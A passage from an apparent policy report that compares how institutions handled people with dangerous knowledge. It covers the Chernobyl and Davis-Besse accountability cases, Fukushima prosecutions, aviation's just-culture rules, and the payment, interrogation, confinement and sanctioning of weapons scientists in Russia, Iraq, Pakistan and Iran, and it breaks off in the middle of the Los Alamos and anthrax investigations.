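INSAG-7 still faulted the operators. When they could not raise the reactor's power to the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the plan on the spot and began the test at 200. The IAEA's advisers considered this the most reprehensible thing the staff had done, because the staff knew that the reactor was in a very different condition from the one intended. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, rejected even this criticism and attributed the accident entirely to the design. By then he had served four years in prison. In a later article for Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, he recalled writing to the head of the IAEA in 1987, the year of his trial, to correct an assumption about the cooling water. He had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, but he was right that the first official account had left out the fault in the rods.

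The Soviet Union had about a dozen other reactors of almost the same design as Chernobyl's, and sending that plant's managers to a labour camp did not make the others any safer. Soviet engineers made a similar accident less likely by modifying those reactors, which they did independently of the trial and while the official account still blamed the operators.

### Davis-Besse and the exclusion of David Geisen

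The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident, though no radiation escaped. In March 2002 staff found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a quarter of an inch thick still held in the cooling water.

The NRC had raised this danger the summer before. It asked the owners of similar reactors how they had inspected the nozzles in the vessel lid for cracks and what had obstructed the inspections. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, sent three replies and met NRC staff repeatedly. The company and the NRC agreed that the plant could run until February 2002 instead of shutting by the end of December for an inspection. FirstEnergy failed to explain in its replies that heavy deposits of boric acid had hidden much of the lid from the inspection camera.

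The NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to employees as well as the companies that hold licences. It forbids them to deliberately cause a violation, or to give the NRC or their employer information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC.

On 4 January 2006 the agency applied it to David Geisen, who had been the plant's manager of design engineering. The evidence is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *David Geisen; Order Prohibiting Involvement in NRC-Licensed Activities (Effective Immediately)* (2006). In June 2001 Geisen had signed an internal memorandum saying that leakage had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles. He then approved all three replies as the manager responsible for their accuracy. In October he told NRC staff that the company had inspected 100 per cent of the lid, but added that it could not reach some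 areas. He also labelled the photographs in the third reply. Many showed a different nozzle from the one on the label, and several were copies of other photographs with different labels.

The order barred Geisen from all work licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for five years, and required him to report his first licensed job in the five years after that. An NRC enforcement panel had chosen five years partly because another former employee had received the same ban for equally serious misconduct. At the same time, the NRC barred two of Geisen's former colleagues for five years and a third for one year. Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer against whom the NRC had acted in 2005, eventually settled and accepted a ban until April 2010, according to the agency's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*.

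Geisen's ban took effect at once, before any judge had considered it. He had 20 days to request a hearing before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges inside the NRC, and could appeal its decision to the agency's commissioners. He could also ask the judges to suspend the ban in the meantime, but he would have to show that it rested on suspicion or error rather than adequate evidence.

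He asked for the hearing and waited almost three years for it. Federal prosecutors had charged him over the same statements, so the NRC's staff asked the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board to put the NRC case on hold. The Board refused, and the staff took the dispute to the commissioners, who issued their decision in July 2006 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2006). The Board did not issue its *Notice of Evidentiary Hearing* (2008) until 21 November 2008.

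By then a jury had convicted Geisen, and a judge had sentenced him to four months of home confinement and three years of probation. The NRC's staff told the Board that the conviction settled the question, because the jury must have found that he actually knew the statements were false. But the trial judge had told the jurors they could also convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. *Post-Trial Brief of David Geisen* argued that negligence was not deliberate misconduct.

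In 2009 two of the three judges found that the NRC staff had not proved actual knowledge, and they set aside the order banning Geisen. The commissioners upheld that decision in August 2010, a month after a federal appeals court had upheld his conviction. The two results are compatible because the jury could convict him for wilful ignorance, while the NRC's rule required actual knowledge.

The ban had run for more than three and a half years before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board overturned it. Geisen then applied for over $250,000 in legal costs. The Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys’ Fees)* (2011) refused the application because the law on recovering costs from the government did not cover such hearings and the staff's case, though unsuccessful, had been substantially justified. The judges did not decide whether Geisen had incurred the costs himself,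 given that his former employer had agreed to indemnify him.

During the case, the Board had asked whether an immediate ban violated Geisen's right to due process. The NRC's investigators had finished their report in August 2003, but the agency waited more than two years before banning him with immediate effect, which makes the urgency hard to defend. A different Board later intervened much sooner in the case of Joseph Shea, a former vice-president of the Tennessee Valley Authority who was banned for five years in a case about discrimination against an employee. Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness* describes how the Board lifted the ban's immediate effect, which allowed Shea to contest the ban before serving it.

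Geisen and his colleagues shared the blame for Davis-Besse with the NRC. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In its order against Geisen, the agency maintains that it would probably have closed the plant if it had known the true condition of the lid. Both may be true, but excluding Geisen could not remedy a bad decision by the NRC's own officials.

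### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. The central question in the criminal case that followed was whether executives of TEPCO, the plant's owner, should have foreseen such a large wave. In 2008 the company's engineers had used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, had the company ask a society of civil engineers to study the forecast instead of ordering a sea wall.

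Japanese prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens chosen by lot can review such decisions, and votes in 2014 and 2015 forced an indictment. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, for professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The charge covered the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who did not survive the evacuation.

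In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted all three. It held that the earthquake forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant until they had protected it. The High Court agreed in 2023, and Katsumata died the following year. In March 2025, 14 years after the accident, the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final.

In 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed regulators as well as TEPCO. In a shareholders' lawsuit, one court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO more than 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the order in June 2025. The criminal court had to decide only whether the executives had foreseen enough to be criminally liable, so the acquittals do not establish that they managed the risk well.

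Japan has convicted more junior people of much the same offence. In 2001 a trainee air traffic controller confused two flight numbers, and two airliners came so close that one had to dive, injuring about 100 people on board. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the trainee and a supervisor in 2010. A court can connect a wrong instruction with an injury seconds later much more easily than it can connect the Fukushima deaths with a decision three years earlier to commission another study. Two cases do not prove that criminal negligence law favours executives, but Chernobyl's designers also made their mistakes years before the explosion and never faced trial.

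The Fukushima inquiries also had trouble keeping testimony private. A government committee interviewed hundreds of people to find out what had happened, without seeking to hold individuals responsible. Masao Yoshida, the plant's manager, had asked it not to publish his interviews. In 2014, after his death, a newspaper obtained the transcript and accused his staff of fleeing against orders. The government then published the transcript, and the newspaper withdrew its story.

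### Separating safety from blame

Aviation has rules designed to prevent this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets them out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil flying. Under the annex, a state running a safety investigation may not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority, often a court, decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely damage to that investigation and future ones. Police can still investigate a crash and prosecutors can charge the pilot, but they normally have to gather their own evidence.

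An English court applied this test after a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in 2015, killing 11 people. The police wanted film from cockpit cameras and the pilot's statements to accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court released the film but withheld the statements, because pilots might otherwise stop talking to investigators. Prosecutors still charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

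Geisen had no such protection. In March 2002 he told a consultant studying the damage at Davis-Besse that some boric acid had stayed on the lid after the inspection in 2000. In June he told company interviewers that the inspection had clearly not followed the plant's procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used both answers as evidence in the order that barred him. Both answers helped explain the failure, but an engineer who had read the order might not have given them.

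The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, began to protect people who reported safety problems after an airliner flew into a hill near Washington in December 1974. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the hill. They told their company, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The FAA set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and began removing the names. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

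Evidence that fear of punishment discourages staff from reporting incidents comes mainly from air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Incident reports then fell by about half, according to accounts from within the profession.

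These comparisons come from only a few organisations. Denmark also made reporting compulsory and set up a new system for it, which must explain part of the increase. The Dutch fall is harder to explain in another way, though fewer incidents may have occurred. A larger number of reports does not prove that accidents became rarer, but an organisation has to hear about a fault before it can correct it.

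People may also hide a problem when they expect nobody to punish them for it. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing himself and the 149 others on board. He had concealed a mental illness from his employer, and doctors who knew of it had not told the airline or the aviation authority. French investigators found that one reason pilots do not report such illnesses is that they fear losing their licence and income, and called for clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality. Confidentiality may encourage pilots to seek treatment, but in this case it also allowed a dangerous pilot to continue flying.

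### Where just culture draws the line

Immunity can protect reckless staff in a similar way. If an engineer falsifies an inspection and then admits it to a safety investigator, a promise never to act on his answers could leave him in charge of the next inspection. Relatives of people killed in an accident may also reasonably object if the state knows who acted recklessly and does nothing.

Aviation's answer to this objection is "just culture". A 2014 European Union regulation protects staff from punishment for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. It protects a controller who misreads a call sign at the end of a long shift, but not one who ignores an alarm to finish his meal. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in those circumstances.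 If so, punishing the individual leaves the next person just as likely to make the mistake.

By this standard, the Chernobyl operators should not have gone to prison for failing to foresee what the control rods would do, because the people who knew of the fault had never made its importance clear to them. Their decision to rewrite the test during the night looks worse. Yet the IAEA's advisers assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants, so another crew might well have done the same. Even a deliberate violation can therefore be excusable by Reason's standard if everybody in the organisation breaks the rules. The managers who tolerate the habit then deserve more attention than the shift on duty.

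Geisen's case shows a different weakness, which is that managers are safer not asking whether a statement is true if a regulator can exclude only those who knew it was false. The European regulation deals with this better because it withdraws protection from anyone who shows a severe disregard of an obvious risk. But it also makes it easier for the authorities to judge people with hindsight, since a risk looks much more obvious after an accident than before.

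Staff also need to know who will decide whether their conduct is punishable. The Dutch controllers were following their profession's rules on reporting when a prosecutor with no aviation background took a different view of the incident. Dutch prosecutors later adopted a policy of not charging people over incidents they had reported themselves, unless they acted with intent or gross negligence.

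## Scientists of dismantled weapons programmes, from 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the scientists who had built its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost their employer. Most had done nothing that anybody wanted to punish them for, but they still knew how to make the weapons, and scrapping warheads could not remove that knowledge. Any ban on a technology leaves behind experts who know how to build it, and so would the halt to superintelligence research proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

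State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about fifty research and production centres that had worked on biological weapons, and thousands of their scientists lost their jobs or much of their work. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport who were about to fly to North Korea with their families.

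The United States and Europe could not stop scientists at Russia's border, as Russia could, and did not know how many there were, so they offered the scientists money to stay.

### The International Science and Technology Center

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It made its first grants in 1994, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed a year later. Teams of scientists applied for grants by proposing civilian research. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify that the team's senior members had worked on weapons. The centre then sent approved proposals to the donors, who each chose which projects to fund.

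GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how the American side chose which projects to fund. One group of officials checked whether a project conflicted with US policy, for instance because the institute was also working with Iranians. Outside scientists judged its merit. Another group looked for military uses, and rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. Senior weapons scientists had to make up at least half of a project's team. For a meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 acceptable and funded 31.

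The centre paid the money directly into each scientist's bank account. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4.

By the end of 2000 the United States had paid about 9,700 senior weapons scientists through the two centres, and all the donors together had paid about 21,000. Officials estimated that the former Soviet Union had between 30,000 and 75,000 such scientists, so the American programme had reached between 12 and 32 per cent of them. Schweitzer (2012), the ISTC's first executive director, says that more than 30,000 former weapons scientists eventually took part in its work. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) gives a figure of about 74,000, but this counts everyone who worked on a project. ISTC's *Annual Report 2015* values the 2,832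 projects the centre had supported since 1994 at about $887 million, or roughly $12,000 for each of the 74,000 participants over two decades, including equipment and overheads.

Not every recipient of this kind of aid was a weapons scientist. The US Energy Department ran a similar programme, and GAO later examined 97 of its projects. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists employed on them did not claim any weapons experience. The House Committee on Homeland Security also drew attention to GAO's finding that institutes had used the programme to hire and keep younger scientists. In those cases, American money may have helped to train a new generation of the scientists whose expertise had caused concern.

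### What the monitors could see

The ISTC's grants gave foreigners the right to inspect institutes that had been secret a few years earlier. The centre's staff, most of them Russian, spent at least a day at the institute during each project. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with accounts and asked to see results. The centre released each payment only after checking the institute's quarterly financial report. Pentagon auditors carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, bringing technical experts on 44 of them, and mostly found poor timekeeping. Officials at the Kyiv centre said the worst violation they had uncovered was by a scientist who charged for days he spent in hospital and then repaid the money.

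The monitors had to give the institute 20 to 35 days' notice and could examine only the work the centre was paying for, which left out most of what the scientists did. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters spent 100 days or fewer on them, and nearly half spent 50 or fewer. Only 207 worked on them full time. The contracts did not forbid the others from spending the rest of the year on Russian nuclear weapons, and the State Department told GAO that tracking them would be impractical.

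The centre's defenders thought this criticism misunderstood its purpose. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), the ISTC never intended to move every weapons scientist into full-time civilian work. It aimed to give them less reason to sell their knowledge abroad, and a scientist who divided his week between Russian warheads and cancer drugs was not working for Iran. This is a fair reply, but it means that the audits could show only that the donors were getting the research they paid for, not that nobody was selling secrets.

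Russia also decided which institutes could apply. Four biological institutes under its defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the State Department had no access to their senior scientists. A government with a weapons programme to hide could keep its staff out of the scheme.

Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do the damage from home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that institutions in the former Soviet Union were increasingly spreading knowledge by training foreigners. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

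### Russia's withdrawal

The grants kept people in work but rarely led to permanent civilian jobs. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who supported the programme, said in Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (2003) that calling it a welfare programme was legitimate. Companies hesitated to invest in Russia's closed nuclear cities, where visitors had to give 45 days' notice and could still be turned away.

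According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree on 11 August 2010 confirming that Russia intended to leave the centre. That year the centre still made grants to more than 11,000 scientists, and 342 of its 448 continuing projects were in Russia. Russia stayed until 2015 so that its scientists could finish their work. The Moscow office closed that July, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

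Russian officials said the centre had done its job and that the country no longer needed foreign aid programmes that reached into its security establishment. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia, as its economy grew, had come to see the centre as obsolete. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* notes that security agencies and officials had also complained for years about the centre's tax-free status. Schweitzer thinks the decisive reason was probably that nobody in the Russian government wanted to be responsible for it any longer. When the grants stopped, the donors also lost their right to visit the institutes.

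### Would the scientists have gone?

In 2003 Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq (Ball and Gerber, 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). The question was about a one-year job, according to a White House assessment, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* (2004).

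Half of the scientists had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied and been refused, and 38 per cent had never applied. Among those with a grant, 12 per cent would consider such a job, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. With about 300 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain this gap. (The two percentages imply an overall share of 18 or 19 per cent, a little below the 21 per cent that Ball gave in a lecture.)

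It is less clear that the grants caused the gap. Donors chose the best proposals, so the scientists who won grants may already have had better prospects and more friends in the West. The fairest comparison would be with scientists who applied and failed, but there were only about 70 of them, and the headline figure combines them with people who never applied. Ball and Gerber's best evidence against this objection is the result reported in their conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go. If grant winners were less willing only because they were already more successful, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. Foreign donors may still have picked different people, such as those who spoke English and wanted a career in Europe.

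The survey also missed many of the people who mattered most, because the atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, which employed most of Russia's nuclear weapons designers. The scientists in the sample who had done weapons-related work were no more or less willing to go than the others. The State Department office that ran the grants also commissioned the survey, which is a reason to want a second survey but doesn't make the results wrong.

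Scientists could tell an interviewer that they would consider a job in Syria without committing themselves to anything, and one who was really negotiating with Iran would have good reason to say no. If a fifth of the scientists had acted on their answers, thousands would have gone abroad. According to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000), few had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Few may ever have received an offer, and Russia could stop people who had recently held state secrets from travelling abroad.

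But even a very small number of scientists can do harm. In 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The agency had been told that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme, and it had strong indications that his work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives. Newspapers identified him as a former Soviet scientist, who denied helping with a bomb. He would have gone to Iran while the ISTC was expanding.

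### Questioning scientists in Iraq

The ISTC depended on the consent of the government whose scientists it paid. In Iraq, inspectors had to find out whether Saddam Hussein still had illegal weapons while he remained in power and could punish anyone who talked. UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, entitled the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's other weapons, to the names of everyone who had worked on the programmes. Inspectors could interview anyone in private, wherever they chose, and take the person abroad with family members. In earlier interviews, Iraqi officials had sat in the room and interrupted, and some witnesses had clearly been intimidated.

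Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had supplied the names of about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes, while previous inspectors had known of more than 3,500. His team had invited 11 people to private interviews in Baghdad, but all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate. By 7 March the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had agreed. Blix was about to request the first interviews abroad when the United States and its allies invaded.

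Blix suggested that the scientists wanted evidence that they had said nothing their government would object to. A scientist who spoke to inspectors alone would have had no such evidence. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Council in February that Iraq had made scientists sign papers acknowledging that disclosure was punishable by death, and that it would treat anyone interviewed abroad as a spy. Much else in Powell's speech turned out to be false, but the scientists would have known what Saddam's police could do even without signing such papers.

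A scientist who left the country could take his wife and children, but his parents, brothers and cousins would probably stay behind. The resolution did not promise anyone asylum, and Blix said his inspectors would not abduct people or act as a defection agency. Faleh Hassan, a physicist, told reporters in January that an American inspector had offered to get him out of Iraq on the pretext of medical treatment for his wife. He refused. Inspectors had found about 3,000 pages of documents at his home, many of them about using lasers to enrich uranium, but the IAEA concluded that they described work it already knew about.

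Many people outside Iraq took the scientists' refusals to talk as a sign that they were hiding weapons. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Most of those who refused had no current weapons to reveal. Their silence was evidence of fear, and it would have looked much the same whether or not the weapons existed.

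The occupying forces then detained many of them. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, surrendered in April 2003 and truthfully told German television that Iraq had no banned weapons, but the Americans still detained him. Like the physicists at Farm Hall, these detainees were useful mainly for what they knew, but honest answers could not satisfy captors who were asking about weapons that did not exist. Mohammed Munim al-Azmirli, a chemist, died in American custody in early 2004, and an Iraqi autopsy found that he had suffered a blow to the head. In March 2005 Charles Duelfer, who headed the survey group, wrote that the questioning was exhausted and that there was no further reason to hold many of the detainees for what they knew about weapons. Rihab Taha and Huda Ammash, who had both worked on biological weapons, remained in custody without charge until that December.

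Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's effort to enrich uranium with centrifuges, came forward voluntarily after Saddam fell. In 1991 he had buried plans and key components under his garden, and he kept quiet about them through more than a decade of inspections. He contacted the Americans through a former inspector and gave them everything. Soldiers still arrested him briefly, but he and his family later moved to the United States. He could talk once the government he feared had gone, and he had physical evidence that he was telling the truth.

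### The confinement of A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, worked with a network of foreign businessmen to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme and named its suppliers.

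Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. He took full responsibility and said the government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and put him under house arrest in Islamabad. Pakistan never tried him, so the army avoided a public examination of how he could have shipped such equipment abroad without its knowledge.

Pakistan never let the IAEA or American officials question Khan, so they had to submit questions to Pakistani officials and rely on the answers they got back. The IAEA made more progress with physical evidence, which it could test without having to trust Khan. In 2005 Pakistan sent it some old centrifuge components, and scientists used them to show that most of the highly enriched uranium traces found on Iranian equipment had probably come from Pakistan, as Iran had claimed.

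In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said the government had handed it to him to read. The Islamabad High Court declared him a free citizen on 6 February 2009, but its ruling included a confidential agreement with the government about his security. Guards continued to control his movements and visitors. He was still asking Pakistan's courts for freedom of movement in 2020, the year before he died.

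House arrest no doubt made it harder for Khan to find new customers, but investigators had already exposed his network, and his existing customers kept the designs. It also kept him away from foreign investigators, who wanted to know whether he had sold to anyone else and how much the army knew, and Pakistan's government had good reasons not to let them find out.

### Listing Iranian scientists

The UN Security Council can restrict a person's finances and travel abroad, though it cannot imprison them. Resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, named people involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. It required every UN member to freeze those people's assets in its territory and stop anyone there from giving them money. Resolutions in 2008 and 2010 also required states to refuse them entry or transit. A country need not turn away its own citizens, and there are exemptions for basic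 living expenses and some approved journeys. Nobody has to prove a charge in court before a person is listed. A listed person can petition the UN for removal, but governments decide whether to grant it.

The sanctions list showed how little the Security Council could find out about Iran's nuclear work. In 2007 the Council added Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. His entry recorded that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. The agency still did not get to interview him after he was listed.

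Scientists with a secure job at home and no foreign bank account had little to lose. The Council also listed the physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani in 2007, and four years later he became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The measures probably did more to discourage foreign companies and universities from working with listed scientists than to change what those scientists did in Iran.

Naming scientists publicly also carried a risk. In November 2010 attackers on motorcycles attached bombs to the cars of two Iranian physicists in Tehran, killing one and wounding Abbasi-Davani. Iranian officials complained that the UN list had helped to identify him as a target. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi-Davani and other nuclear scientists in June 2025. An intelligence service would hardly have needed the list to find them, but a scientist deciding whether to give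 his name to inspectors could reasonably have worried about who else would see it.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal the Council removed some of the names in January 2016, and the restrictions on the others expired in October 2023. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was failing to keep its commitments. This gave the Council 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. It did not, so the old resolutions came back into force on 27 September, New York time, restoring restrictions on 43 people. The names dated from 2006 to 2010, so they included people who had since died, among them Fakhrizadeh. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are legally back, so an Iranian scientist barred from France may still be able to work in Russia.

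### What each method could prevent and verify

| Method | What it could prevent | What it could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Paying (former Soviet Union) | Sales of knowledge by people who needed money | Work on the funded project, but nothing outside it |
| Questioning (Iraq) | Nothing directly | Past work, if the witness felt safe and documents or equipment supported the account |
| Listing (Iran) | Travel and payments through countries that enforced the ban | Nothing about the person's current work |
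| Confining (Pakistan) | Travel and new deals while the restrictions lasted | Only what the government holding the person chose to pass on |

Paying the scientists was sensible because poverty had caused the problem. Money would not have stopped Khan, who was rich and a national hero when he sold his centrifuges. House arrest could contain one famous man, but no government could have put 30,000 Soviet scientists under guard, and Russia would not have wanted to.

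None of the four methods could prove that a scientist had kept his knowledge to himself. The White House assessment, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, credits the grants with helping to keep the Soviet experts at home, but says officials still had more to do to show that the recipients had stayed in peaceful work. Inspectors in Iraq had the same difficulty, because they could examine documents and centrifuges but had no way to verify a scientist's denials. The ISTC did at least give scientists a reason to let foreigners in, and an auditor who returned every year had some chance of noticing that a team was neglecting a peaceful project such as a cancer drug.

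The United States tried to pay Iraqi scientists as well. By 2004 the State Department was designing a programme of civilian work for them, after reports that Iran had approached some of Iraq's weapons and missile experts. American forces were still detaining some of the scientists' former colleagues.

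## Investigating and vetting insiders after Los Alamos and the anthrax letters, 1999–2011

From 1999 the United States investigated its own laboratory staff, first over suspected espionage at Los Alamos and then over letters containing anthrax spores. In both cases the authorities suspected an insider, someone who had misused legitimate access to secrets or dangerous material. They jailed one scientist in conditions for which a judge later apologised, and publicly suspected another who had never had access to the batch of anthrax in the letters. The government also introduced new vetting rules. Their value depends on how well checks can identify one dangerous person among thousands of harmless ones.

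### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a mechanical engineer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a naturalised American citizen, had copied files from the laboratory's secure computers onto tapes. In December 1999 federal prosecutors obtained a 59-count indictment against him. Of those counts, 39 fell under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. Nobody seriously disputed that Lee had copied the files, so the case depended on why he had done it.

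The judge, James Parker, held a three-day hearing that month on whether to release Lee before trial, which American law normally favours. Prosecutors persuaded him that Lee would endanger the nation even if released under the strictest conditions. Lee stayed in a county jail, in solitary confinement except for one hour a week with his family. Parker urged the government to ease these restrictions and was disappointed that it did not do so promptly.

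By August 2000 Parker had seen more evidence, and he ordered Lee's release. The government appealed, still arguing that Lee was an extreme danger, but on 13 September it agreed to free him with almost no restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Lee pleaded guilty to one count of wilfully keeping a tape of restricted defence data. The guideline range was 37 to 41 months, but under the plea agreement Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. The government dropped the other 58 counts.

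Parker thought Lee deserved punishment and had run some risk of conviction at trial. But he said the government had misled him in December, and he could not understand why it was suddenly willing to release Lee. He noted that officials had agreed to the release shortly before they were due to give him many documents. He had also ordered officials to produce material for Lee's claim of selective prosecution, including an Energy Department report on racial profiling.

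"I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee," Parker said, adding that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation", according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. The next day President Clinton called the affair "quite troubling", according to Salon's *No apologies* (2000). His attorney general, Janet Reno, who had personally approved the Atomic Energy Act charges, said she felt very comfortable with her department's decisions, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Janet Reno's Weekly News Briefing* (2000). Two Senate committees questioned officials about the case later that month.

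The government most urgently needed to find out what had happened to seven tapes. In the plea bargain, Lee agreed to explain this under oath, to answer questions for six hours a day on ten days, and to remain available for another year. In return, his answers were legally protected, as in a compelled interview. If he lied about the tapes, the agreement would be void and he could face the original charges again.

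The government might have obtained much of this without jailing him. On 10 December 1999, the day Lee's custody began, his lawyer offered to have him explain the missing tapes while on a polygraph (lie detector). Prosecutors later said the lawyer had withdrawn the offer. Parker had asked both sides to pursue it and regretted that nothing came of it. Detention could have stopped Lee from passing the tapes to someone else, but he had made the tape covered by his guilty plea in 1994, five years before he was detained, and could have passed it on in that time.

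Lee's case differed from that of Qian Xuesen, whom the United States held back for five years because of what he knew. Officials dealing with Lee were worried about particular objects, which he could help to account for. The polygraph played little part in the final agreement. Both sides accepted that experts might disagree about the result of any future test and agreed not to submit such a result to a court.

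### The search for the sender of the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters inside carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Death to America". Investigators did not know at first whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) gives the government's account of the next seven years, but that account was never tested in court.

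Suspicion fell on laboratories because of the bacteria. All five people who died were infected with the same strain, Ames, which scientists have found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The FBI established that 15 American laboratories and three abroad had held it before the attacks. None of the American laboratories was known to keep it as a powder, so the sender must have dried it and probably knew how to use laboratory equipment. The spores were also very pure and concentrated, like those that vaccine researchers use. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had kept the strain since its discovery.

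The FBI could not be sure that the official register of anthrax laboratories was complete, so agents compiled their own list from transfer records, interviews, published papers and subpoenas to more than 100 high-containment laboratories. They then used access records to identify, as far as they could, everyone who might have had access to the strain.

The investigators made preliminary enquiries into 1,040 people and looked closely at more than 400 of them. They gave priority to people who had access to the strain, the skill to prepare it or a possible motive, and to people whom others had accused. One was a foreign-born microbiologist who lived near Princeton, where the sender had posted the letters, and who had allegedly made anti-American remarks. Another was a researcher whose unusual behaviour had prompted a former colleague to call the FBI. A third had died more than a year before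 the letters were posted. The FBI eventually ruled out all three.

### Steven Hatfill

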